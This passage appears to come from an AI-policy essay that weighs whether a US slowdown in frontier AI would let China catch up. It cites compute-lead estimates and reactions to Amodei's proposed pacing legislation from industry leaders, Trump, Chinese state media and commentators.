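ChinaTalk argues that if American companies slowed down, China would also slow to some extent, even without an agreement, because it would have less to follow. The article points out that cutting compute would shorten the American lead by less than people expect. With the compute formula at its faster growth rate, a 16-fold American advantage in compute gives a lead of about 13 months, before accounting for Chinese copying. If American companies gave up half their compute, the advantage would be eightfold and the lead just under ten months, a loss of only about three months.

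A cap on the growth of American training compute would shrink the US lead much more than a single cut would. If American training compute stopped growing and China's effective compute kept growing as fast as the frontier's has, China would close a 16-fold gap in about 13 months. China's chip shortage would probably make it take longer, but the US would lose more of its lead every month the cap lasted.

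A complete halt would carry a further danger. Chinese companies would first copy everything American companies had already released and then build on it, and any progress they made after catching up would put them ahead. A halt could therefore eliminate the American lead in roughly the time China needs to match the current frontier, which is about a year on the ECI. ChinaTalk's estimate of 13 to 14 months without following doesn't mean the United States could stop for a year and still be ahead, because it assumes that Chinese companies rely on their own research alone. ChinaTalk's conclusion that the United States would probably keep its lead is more convincing for the scenarios it considers, which involve slower progress and later releases, not a halt.

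Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposed slowdown, according to Alberto. Alberto thinks it need not endanger Western dominance because China is too far behind. President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, cited in Kumari's *AI slow down*, 2026). *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sided with Trump.

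Chinese state media objected for the opposite reason. China Daily saw the plan as an attempt to "blunt China's AI advance", win favourable policy at home and keep investors interested, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. It also said that a safety framework without China would not be truly global, and it welcomed a planned safety dialogue between the two governments. Leavy and China Daily can't both be right about who would benefit. ChinaTalk estimates that in a moderate slowdown, the United States would lose part of its lead and China would lose some of the progress it gets from following.

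Others question whether the lead should decide if the United States slows down. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he argues that Amodei mostly asserts rather than demonstrates that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before slowing down became acceptable, and nobody had a clear answer. She concluded that the implicit answer is always a larger lead, in which case no lead would be enough.

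*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines possible legislation that includes speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds its own successors. A strict limit would hold back the development most likely to widen the American lead. If it applied only to American companies, it would help China more than delaying American model releases would, since delays mostly leave Chinese developers with less to copy.

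Amodei still wants the United States to keep its export controls while it pursues cooperation with China, and he welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts that this strategy is consistent, arguing that Anthropic's own race to superintelligence pushes other companies to race too.
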